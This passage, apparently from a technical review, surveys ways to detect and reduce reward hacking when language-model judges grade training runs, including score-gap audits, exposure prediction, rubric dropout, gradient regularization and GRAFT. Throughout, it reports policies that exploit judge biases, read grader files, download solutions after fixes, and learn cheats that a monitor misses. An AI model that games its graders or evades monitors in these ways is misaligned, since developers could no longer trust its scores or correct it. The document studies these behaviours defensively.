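The simplest result to track is the score gap, the training judge's average score minus the reference score for the same answers. Changes in the gap matter more than its size, because a strict reference judge produces a gap from the start. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, the average over 300 tasks has a margin of error of about 0.023, so a rise of 0.01 is probably noise.

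Wang and colleagues used a score gap to estimate when the model began exploiting the biases they had planted. They looked for the first step at which the gap passed a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 and at least 15–30% of the top-scoring answers contained the planted feature. In four of six runs, changing the thresholds within these ranges moved the date by at most 14 steps. In the other two, it moved the date by 46 and 142 steps because the feature was already common or spread gradually, so a developer can't expect a clear starting date in every run.

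The score gap can also hide grading mistakes that cancel out. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly denied credit for 6.8%. If all criteria had equal weight, its scores would be only 3.5 points too high, although 17% of its verdicts were wrong. The share of criteria that only the training judge credits is therefore worth tracking too.

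Mahmoud and colleagues' *exploitation rate* looks only at what the policy has recently gained:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all tasks, and $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. $N_i$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_i$ is 1 if every panel member rejects the criterion. The table shows a single answer with four criteria.

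| Criterion | Weight | Credited at step 100 | Credited at step 125 | Panel members rejecting it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| B | 5 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| C | 3 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| D | 2 | no | yes | 2 of 3 |

The new credits, B, C and D, have a total weight of 10. Of these, the whole panel rejects only C, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. D doesn't count because one panel member accepts it, which makes the rate a cautious estimate. A doesn't count because its credit is old. Only the training judge credits A and C, which make up 7 of the total weight of 14, so half the reward is already doubtful. A developer who followed only the exploitation rate would miss errors that had become permanent, such as the credit for A.

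### What the regrading costs

One call can grade a whole rubric, so 300 tasks and three judges take 900 calls per checkpoint. The 20 checkpoints from step 0 to step 475 take 18,000 calls. The medical run made five passes over 12,519 tasks with sixteen rollouts each, which took about a million training grades. The panel adds less than 2% to the number of calls. If each of its calls costs 20 times as much as a training grade, it adds about 36% to the grading bill.

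Using one reference judge instead of three would reduce that to 12%. It would lose little accuracy, since each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. Grading each criterion separately would be far more expensive, because the rubrics average about 26 criteria and each checkpoint would need some 23,000 calls. In a test on medical answers labeled by experts, separate grading changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

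Regrading misses any error that the reference judges share with the training judge. It also misses harm that the rubric doesn't mention, and tricks that work only on tasks unlike the 300 in the set.

### A signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no reference judge. They put each task's rubric in the policy's own system prompt and sampled ten answers. They then computed the probability the policy gives to each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is the average of

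$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means that the rubric makes a typical token about 1.35 times as likely. The gap closes toward zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. If the policy learns to exploit the judge instead, the gap may stop closing or widen again.

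In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two measures that rise during training will be correlated, so the timing of the peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they peaked together at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400.

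Stopping those medical runs at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score. Stopping at the highest training reward, which came near the end, would have lost 0.45–1.81%. Both losses are small because the panel's score mostly leveled off instead of falling. The same late stop looks worse on HealthBench, where the 7-billion-parameter policy lost a quarter of its gain.

The gap would also close if the policy's answers with the rubric got worse, but the panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Measuring the gap at each checkpoint takes 3,000 answers, about as many as one and a half training steps, so measuring every 25 steps adds about 6% to the number of answers generated during the run.

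This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof because the method relies on the policy interpreting the rubric roughly correctly, which no proof guarantees. A policy too weak to follow a rubric would give a poor signal. Even a good signal shows only that improvement has stopped, so the developer still has to find out which criteria the judge is getting wrong.

### Searching the logs for a spreading feature

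Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches a run's logs for exploitation. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not to the scores with the planted bonus removed. The agent compares early answers with late ones, picks out a feature that may be spreading, and uses a short program to count how often it appears. It then narrows down the step at which the count began to rise sharply.

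The best version found the exploitation in all six runs and dated it an average of 20 steps away from the reference date. General-purpose coding agents also found it every time, but their dates were off by 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 checkpoints, detected nothing in three of the runs. Showing one of them the training scores didn't help. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when most answers have it.

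Each of these runs had one planted bias, but a real judge has many. Several features may also spread at once, some because the work is improving. This kind of agent is best at suggesting which rollouts to send to the reference judge.

### Predicting which weakness the policy will find

Some of this work can happen before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. Their judges compare a maths answer with the known one, yet some of them accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The prediction uses a pattern's *exposure*:

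$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's rollouts that consist of the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts the pattern. With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of rollouts and that the judge accepts 63% of the time produces about 6.5 undeserved rewards per step. If the same pattern made up 0.3% of rollouts, it would produce about 0.5.

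The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever produced such patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce 14 of them at different rates. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The pattern the judge accepted most often took off first in only six, and the policy's most common pattern in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off.

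Accuracy was a poor guide to which judge was safer. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a single wrong answer that the judge accepts gets a large advantage.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Lyu and colleagues also made six runs with only two planted patterns each. In four of them, the pattern that spread first was the one the judge accepted less often, and in three of those four the other pattern later replaced it. In two runs, blocking the winning pattern by rule delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another pattern took over. A developer who fixes one weakness should measure exposure again. The method also needs a list of patterns to test, and a larger policy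 may find one that isn't on it.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict when reward hacking will begin, which they define as the first step at which half of all rollouts exploit a known flaw in a coding environment. For each task, their simulator stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. At each simulated step, it samples results and updates the probabilities for all tasks, using dynamics learned from real runs.

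Trained on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight unseen training setups of a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Its ranking of the setups correlated 0.85 with the actual ranking. Using five real runs of each setup to predict another five was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much from run to run.

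Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose among task orders. With the four they picked, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard ones. Hacking began earlier when training started with easy tasks than under many other orders, and sampling more rollouts per task also made it begin earlier. The simulator needs reference runs on the same tasks and a detector that can already recognize the hack, so it can help a developer postpone a known hack but not discover a new one.

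### When a better policy makes a judge look worse

A drop in a judge's measured accuracy doesn't always mean that the judge has got worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied tasks with two requirements, such as a maths answer that must be correct and must be in a box. Suppose a checker is responsible only for the box, but the developer tests it by how often it scores a random success above a random failure. This ranking accuracy is

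$$(1 - v)\,A_{\text{own}} + v\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $v$ is the share of failures that do have a box. $A_{\text{own}}$ is the checker's accuracy against failures without a box, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ its accuracy against the others. A perfect box checker has an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1 and an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.5, since it can only guess between two boxed answers.

As the policy learns to use the box, nearly all the remaining failures are wrong answers in boxes. In one experiment, the share of failures with boxed answers, $v$, rose from 0.16 to 0.96 while the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 65%. The measured accuracy of a checker that detected boxes perfectly would fall from 0.92 to 0.52. The real checker's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still recognize missing boxes almost perfectly.

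Retraining the checker in response can make it less accurate. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on four checkers that judge whether programs for processing heart recordings stay within memory and speed limits. All four started with a ranking accuracy of 1.00 on the original policy's outputs. Retraining them on the current policy's outputs, labeled by overall success, reduced that accuracy to between 0.52 and 0.91. When the labels instead recorded whether outputs met the limits, one checker still fell to 0.77, because few of the current outputs broke them. Adding an equal number of the original policy's outputs to the training data kept all four at 1.00.

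These were small classifiers, not language models, but the arithmetic applies to any judge that grades each criterion separately. A developer should compare the judge's verdicts on each criterion with labels for that criterion, and keep failures from early checkpoints in both the test set and the retraining data. Without those early failures, labeling soon becomes expensive. If one failed rollout in twenty breaks a given criterion, finding 50 examples requires labeling about 1,000 failures.

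### Auditing 147 environments during one run

A large run may have too many kinds of tasks for a single test set. The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments, each with its own tools and grader. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues describe auditing 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days.

Most of the work was automatic. Programs searched for impossible results, such as a session with two final grades, for environments that lost many sessions to crashes, and for many sessions with exactly the same score. They also searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from a project's website. Finally, the team reconstructed the output of the three best sessions in each environment, about 440 sessions per round.

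The last two checks work because a successful trick often shows up in the scores. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly 28.74, the score for printing "error" every time. In another, an agent scored 1,247 by using a table of stored answers, while the best score without cheating was 289. A bias that adds a few points to every answer would not show up this way, so these checks work better for grading programs than for judges.

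The team made 305 fixes during the run, and many kinds of exploit were first found in rollouts rather than in reviews of the code. Some fixes left other ways to cheat. After the team removed solutions from the stored history of coding projects, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded them from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05. Fixes also make earlier and later scores hard to compare, so a developer should regrade some older rollouts with the new grader.

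### Acting on a reading

The table gives a reasonable response to each pattern when the training score is still rising. These responses are judgments based on the runs above, and the right thresholds depend on how noisy the measurements are.

| Reference score | Share credited only by the training judge | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | Continue |
| Rising | Rising | Audit more accepted rollouts and penalize the errors found |
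| Flat for three checkpoints | Steady | Stop, since the policy has probably learned what it can from these tasks |
| Flat for three checkpoints | Rising | Pause, and retrain or replace the judge |
| Falling beyond the margin of error | Rising | Stop, return to the best checkpoint and change the judge before resuming |

Waiting for three checkpoints takes 75 steps, about a sixth of a run like Mahmoud and colleagues', but the developer loses no quality if it has saved earlier checkpoints. Adding audits is the better response while errors are still uncommon, because audits work best when they start early.

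If the self-internalization gap stops closing or an agent finds a spreading feature, the developer should bring the next regrading forward instead of stopping the run, because neither signal identifies the cause. Every hundred steps or so, a person should also check the reference score by reading a few dozen of the answers that both judges rate highest. If many of them are bad, the developer should change the reference judge or the rubric.

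## Failures a larger grading budget would leave, and remedies that need none

When people find bad answers that every judge rates highly, paying for a better judge may not help. The rubric may not cover what is wrong with those answers, or the best judges may make the same mistake as the cheap one. If most of the errors that judges accept were of these kinds, the price of the judge would matter less than how developers write rubrics and train policies.

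### What rubrics leave out

The clearest evidence comes from the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues graded with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

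To find out why, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria of a second kind, which check whether a claim is true or whether the answer avoids something unwanted. Over training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its share for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise adds about 13 points to the reward and the fall subtracts less than 0.2. A policy that adds several relevant facts and a false one therefore gains much more reward than it loses.

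This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead.

The evidence is correlational. Answers grew longer during training and made more claims, including more incorrect ones, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on corrected rubrics to see whether the damage went away. Judges without a rubric also have their own preferences. Conciseness fell the most, which a developer who wants thorough answers might accept, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse.

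A better judge reduced even this damage. In medicine, the overall quality rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The drops were larger with the weak judge possibly because it gives credit for vague mentions, which encourages padding. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, judges without the rubric preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time.

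Adding criteria against false claims may raise the grading bill. A judge needs to find only one sentence to decide that an answer mentions a drug interaction, but it has to check every statement, perhaps with a web search, to decide that the answer contains nothing false. As a cheaper first step, a developer can add a comparison without the rubric to the regular regrading. With 300 tasks, three judges and both orders of presentation, that takes 1,800 calls per checkpoint. Two or three such checks during the medical run would probably have revealed the problem.

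### Mistakes that good judges share

A better judge may still miss a fault that a criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They suspect the cause is a general difficulty in applying rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model.

Some of these errors may cost little to fix. The most common one, which accounted for 32.9% of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, was crediting a criterion that requires two things when the answer had only one. Splitting such criteria in two needs no extra calls if the judge grades the whole rubric at once, although nobody in this study tested whether it helps.

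Judges of computer sessions also tend to be wrong about the same sessions. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71 between pairs of the top judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For two judges that are each right 89% of the time, this implies that both are wrong on about 4% of sessions, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent.

Because the judges' errors overlapped this much, a three-judge vote gained only about a point. Three judges with independent errors, each 89% accurate, would have reached about 97%. Extra reasoning added a few points to the weakest judge's accuracy but almost nothing to that of the strongest ones, so it helps most where a better model would also have helped.

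On 99% of sessions, at least one judge in the pool was right. But each verdict is a yes or a no, so a pool of two judges, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, would contain the right verdict every time. The 27 judges in this pool range from very lenient to very strict, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how much a better way of combining their verdicts could gain.

Safety judges share even more of their errors. Lee and colleagues tested Jev, the cheap judge in their escalation experiments, on 267 responses that people had labeled harmful, and it passed 30 of them with high confidence. Two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the same 30. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three.

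More expensive judges also missed nine of the ten harmful responses that Jev confidently passed late in training, but the labels are doubtful, since agreement between the two annotators was low (kappa 0.21). If people can't agree on whether a response is harmful, there is no right answer for a stronger judge to give. The developer has to decide what counts as harmful and write that into the judge's instructions.

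### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

Some remedies leave the judge alone and change how the policy learns from it. *Gradient regularization* rests on the idea that many tricks are fragile. True quality should hardly differ between two nearly identical answers, so if a stray bracket makes the judge's grade jump, at least one of the two grades is wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore steer the policy away from places where a small change in its weights changes the reward sharply. They maximize

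$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the penalty exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it with a second gradient. The ordinary gradient of the training loss, $g_1$, points toward lower reward. They move the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $g_1$, compute the gradient $g_2$ there from the same rollouts and grades, return to the original weights and update with

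$$g = g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

Where the reward is smooth, $g_2$ is close to $g_1$ and the update changes little. In the maths experiments $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g_2$, and the policy takes the step it would take from slightly worse weights.

This needs no extra rollouts or judge calls. In one setup, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step. Generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became about 1% longer.

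Ackermann and colleagues trained two small policies on school maths problems. The judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had access to the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The figures for the smaller trained policy are averages of three runs.

| Reward | Training method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
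| None (untrained) | – | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge | No regularization | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge | Penalty for drift from the starting model | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge | Gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Program | No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Program | Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without regularization, the policies learned to add extra brackets and made-up tags that confused the judge. Both policies were less accurate when they learned from the judge instead of a program. Gradient regularization recovered 65% of the lost accuracy for the smaller policy and 93% for the larger one. The program was still the better grader in every comparison.

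The smaller policy did about as well with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularization as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularization. The run with the smaller judge took 84 minutes and the other took 88, a saving of only about 5%. The saving might be larger compared with a judge that costs dozens of times as much, but nobody has shown that gradient regularization can make up for such a large difference in accuracy.

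The method also worked with learned reward models on general requests. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with the usual drift penalty and 44.2% with neither. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with three reward models, regularization helped most with the less accurate ones.

The largest policy tested had 3 billion parameters, and the mathematical argument assumes continuous actions with a clear distance between them, which text doesn't have. A more practical limit is that gradient regularization probably wouldn't stop a policy from exploiting errors that persist when an answer is reworded, such as a rubric that rewards long answers full of relevant facts. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favor a broad region where the reward is wrong, though they didn't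 see this happen.

In their runs, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge, which gives a developer a warning sign without paying for more grading. It would miss the broad kind of error for the same reason.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric dropout* targets tricks that satisfy one criterion over and over, such as a tidy bulleted summary that earns credit for "well-organized" on every task. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step and always keep at least three. The reward becomes

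$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion stays in. All rollouts for a task use the same selection in a given step. Otherwise one rollout might get a higher reward than another just because it faced easier criteria.

Suppose two rollouts are equally far ahead of their group. One leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and the other by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first lead and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for rollouts that depend on one criterion than for those that are better in several ways. A rollout that exploits one criterion still leads on average, so this argument suggests that dropout slows exploitation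 but doesn't stop it. Yang and colleagues offer the argument as an intuition, not an established explanation.

They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, served as the reference judge on benchmarks not used in training. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Every figure except the best score is an average over steps 400 to 600.

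| | Medical, no dropout | Medical, half dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between training judge and reference | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Criteria credited only by training judge (%) | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak, near step 200, would have given a policy that scored 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't measure the reference score often enough to know when to stop.

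The medical gain from dropout may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. The late reference score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

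Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The researchers also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This raised late reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Because there were so few runs, the consistency of the gains across six comparisons is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

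Dropout adds no judge calls, and a developer who grades each criterion in a separate call could skip the dropped ones and save money. But dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. The benchmarks in this experiment also grade with rubrics, so the experiment couldn't detect the kind of damage that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric.

### Confining tricks to weights that can be removed

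A developer who can detect some cheating would normally penalize it, but the policy may then learn to cheat in ways that the detector misses. GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) uses the detector without giving the policy a reason to evade it. It builds on gradient routing, a method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced to control which parts of a network learn from which data. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted it for language models as follows:

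1. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new weights, one to keep and one to discard.
2. The policy produces rollouts with both sets switched on, and every rollout gets its ordinary reward, even if it cheats.
3. A monitor flags some of the cheating. Flagged rollouts update only the discard set, at double strength, while all other rollouts update both sets.
4. On a separate set of tasks where cheating is impossible, the policy trains with only the keep set, so that this set learns to work alone.
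5. After training, they delete the discard set.

They also leave flagged rollouts out of the group average when they compute advantages. Suppose four of eight rollouts cheat and get a reward of 1, two solve the task honestly and also get 1, and two fail and get 0. Leaving out the four that cheat lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5, so an honest solution is 0.5 above the average instead of 0.25.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the environment from the audit experiments, where the policy writes both a solution and the test for it. The monitor caught every test that would pass any solution, but it never caught tests that dropped the rule against reusing numbers or solutions that replaced the problem with an easier one.

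With a penalty for flagged rollouts, the policy stopped using the trick that the monitor could see but removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of rollouts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the policy was honest. With GRAFT, the policy cheated in up to 38% of rollouts while both sets of weights were active, and hardly ever after the researchers deleted the discard set. On versions of the task where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model, as many as with the best alternatives. When the researchers ignored the monitor and updated both sets on every rollout, the policy still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion, so the flags contributed to GRAFT's result.

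The tricks that the monitor couldn't detect never spread under GRAFT. Ward and colleagues think this is partly because the policy was already getting full reward from the detectable trick, so finding another would have gained it little. A penalty removes that reward, which creates an incentive to find other tricks.

They saw the same contrast in six toy tasks with a model of 135 million parameters. In one, words such as "actually" and "indeed" raised the reward, and the monitor missed only "indeed". Penalties taught the model to write "indeed" constantly. GRAFT reduced both visible and hidden cheating, but it often left the model worse at the intended task than penalties did.

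The largest test, on Qwen3-32B, used recorded coding sessions instead of reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labeled a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat on 99 tasks, the trained model never did, while the untrained model did about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, GRAFT wasn't clearly better than several simpler methods, and the researchers ran each method only once.

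GRAFT fails if the policy comes to produce only cheating, because then there is no honest work to learn from. The discarded weights can also contain some useful skill. When the researchers skipped the training on the keep set alone, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks, although skipping it made no significant difference in Countdown-Code. The reinforcement learning experiments used only simple rules as monitors, and the researchers chose tasks where penalties were known to fail. Nobody has tested the method with a language model as the monitor, the case that matters most for someone paying for judges.

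A separate blog post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, replaced the monitor with a direction in the model's activations. In a toy setting, routing by a direction that separates cheating from solving reduced cheating from 32.3% to zero, but so did an unrelated direction that separates vampires from werewolves. The approach did not carry over to realistic settings. A low rate of cheating after deletion therefore doesn't by itself show that the routing signal worked, and a developer who tries GRAFT should also run it with the flags ignored, as Ward and colleagues did.

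### How these remedies compare with a better judge

On rubric tasks, using a stronger judge has a larger measured effect than dropping criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and drew their medical tasks from the same collection of rubrics. Switching to GPT-OSS-120B cut wrong credits about sevenfold over training. Dropping half the criteria reduced the share of criteria that only the training judge credited, by 8% in medicine and 21% in science. The two studies counted errors differently, but that can't explain so large a difference.

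In reinforcement learning, the remedies have also been tested only on small policies, with at most 3 billion parameters for gradient regularization and 8 billion for dropout and GRAFT. A more capable policy might find tricks that are less fragile, satisfy many criteria at once or look nothing like the ones a monitor can flag. The evidence for better judges is limited in the same way, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of up to 32 billion parameters with the weak judge but only a 7-billion-parameter policy with the strong one.

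Gradient regularization and dropout cost so little that a developer can combine either with the best judge the budget allows. The benefit may be smaller with a better judge, since regularization helped most with inaccurate reward models, and Yang and colleagues used dropout only with a weak judge. Neither method justifies keeping a judge known to be bad when a much better one is affordable.

### Which causes money can fix

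Before raising the grading budget, a developer can find out what causes the grading errors. People collect about 100 rollouts that the training judge accepted but they consider bad, then check each one against the rubric and have the expensive judge regrade it.

| What the check shows | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion covers the fault, and the expensive judge marks it as unmet | The training judge is too weak for the criterion | A better judge, or audits by the expensive one |
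| No criterion covers the fault | The rubric omits something that matters | A new criterion, and a test of whether the judge can grade it |
| A criterion covers the fault, but the expensive judge marks it as met | The judges share an error | Clearer wording, tools for checking facts, or human review |

If 60 of the 100 errors come from a weak judge, 25 from the rubric and 15 from shared mistakes, paying for the expensive judge on every rollout would remove at most about 60% of errors, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The reduction could be smaller, because the policy would keep learning and might produce more errors of the other two kinds.

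Money can still help with the other 40, but the developer would have to spend it differently. An expert has to write the missing criteria. A judge that makes the same error as cheaper ones may stop making it once it can run the code or look up the source, which costs more per call but doesn't require a larger model. Where people disagree about whether a rollout is bad, the developer should settle that first, because until then no one can tell whether a more expensive judge is more accurate.
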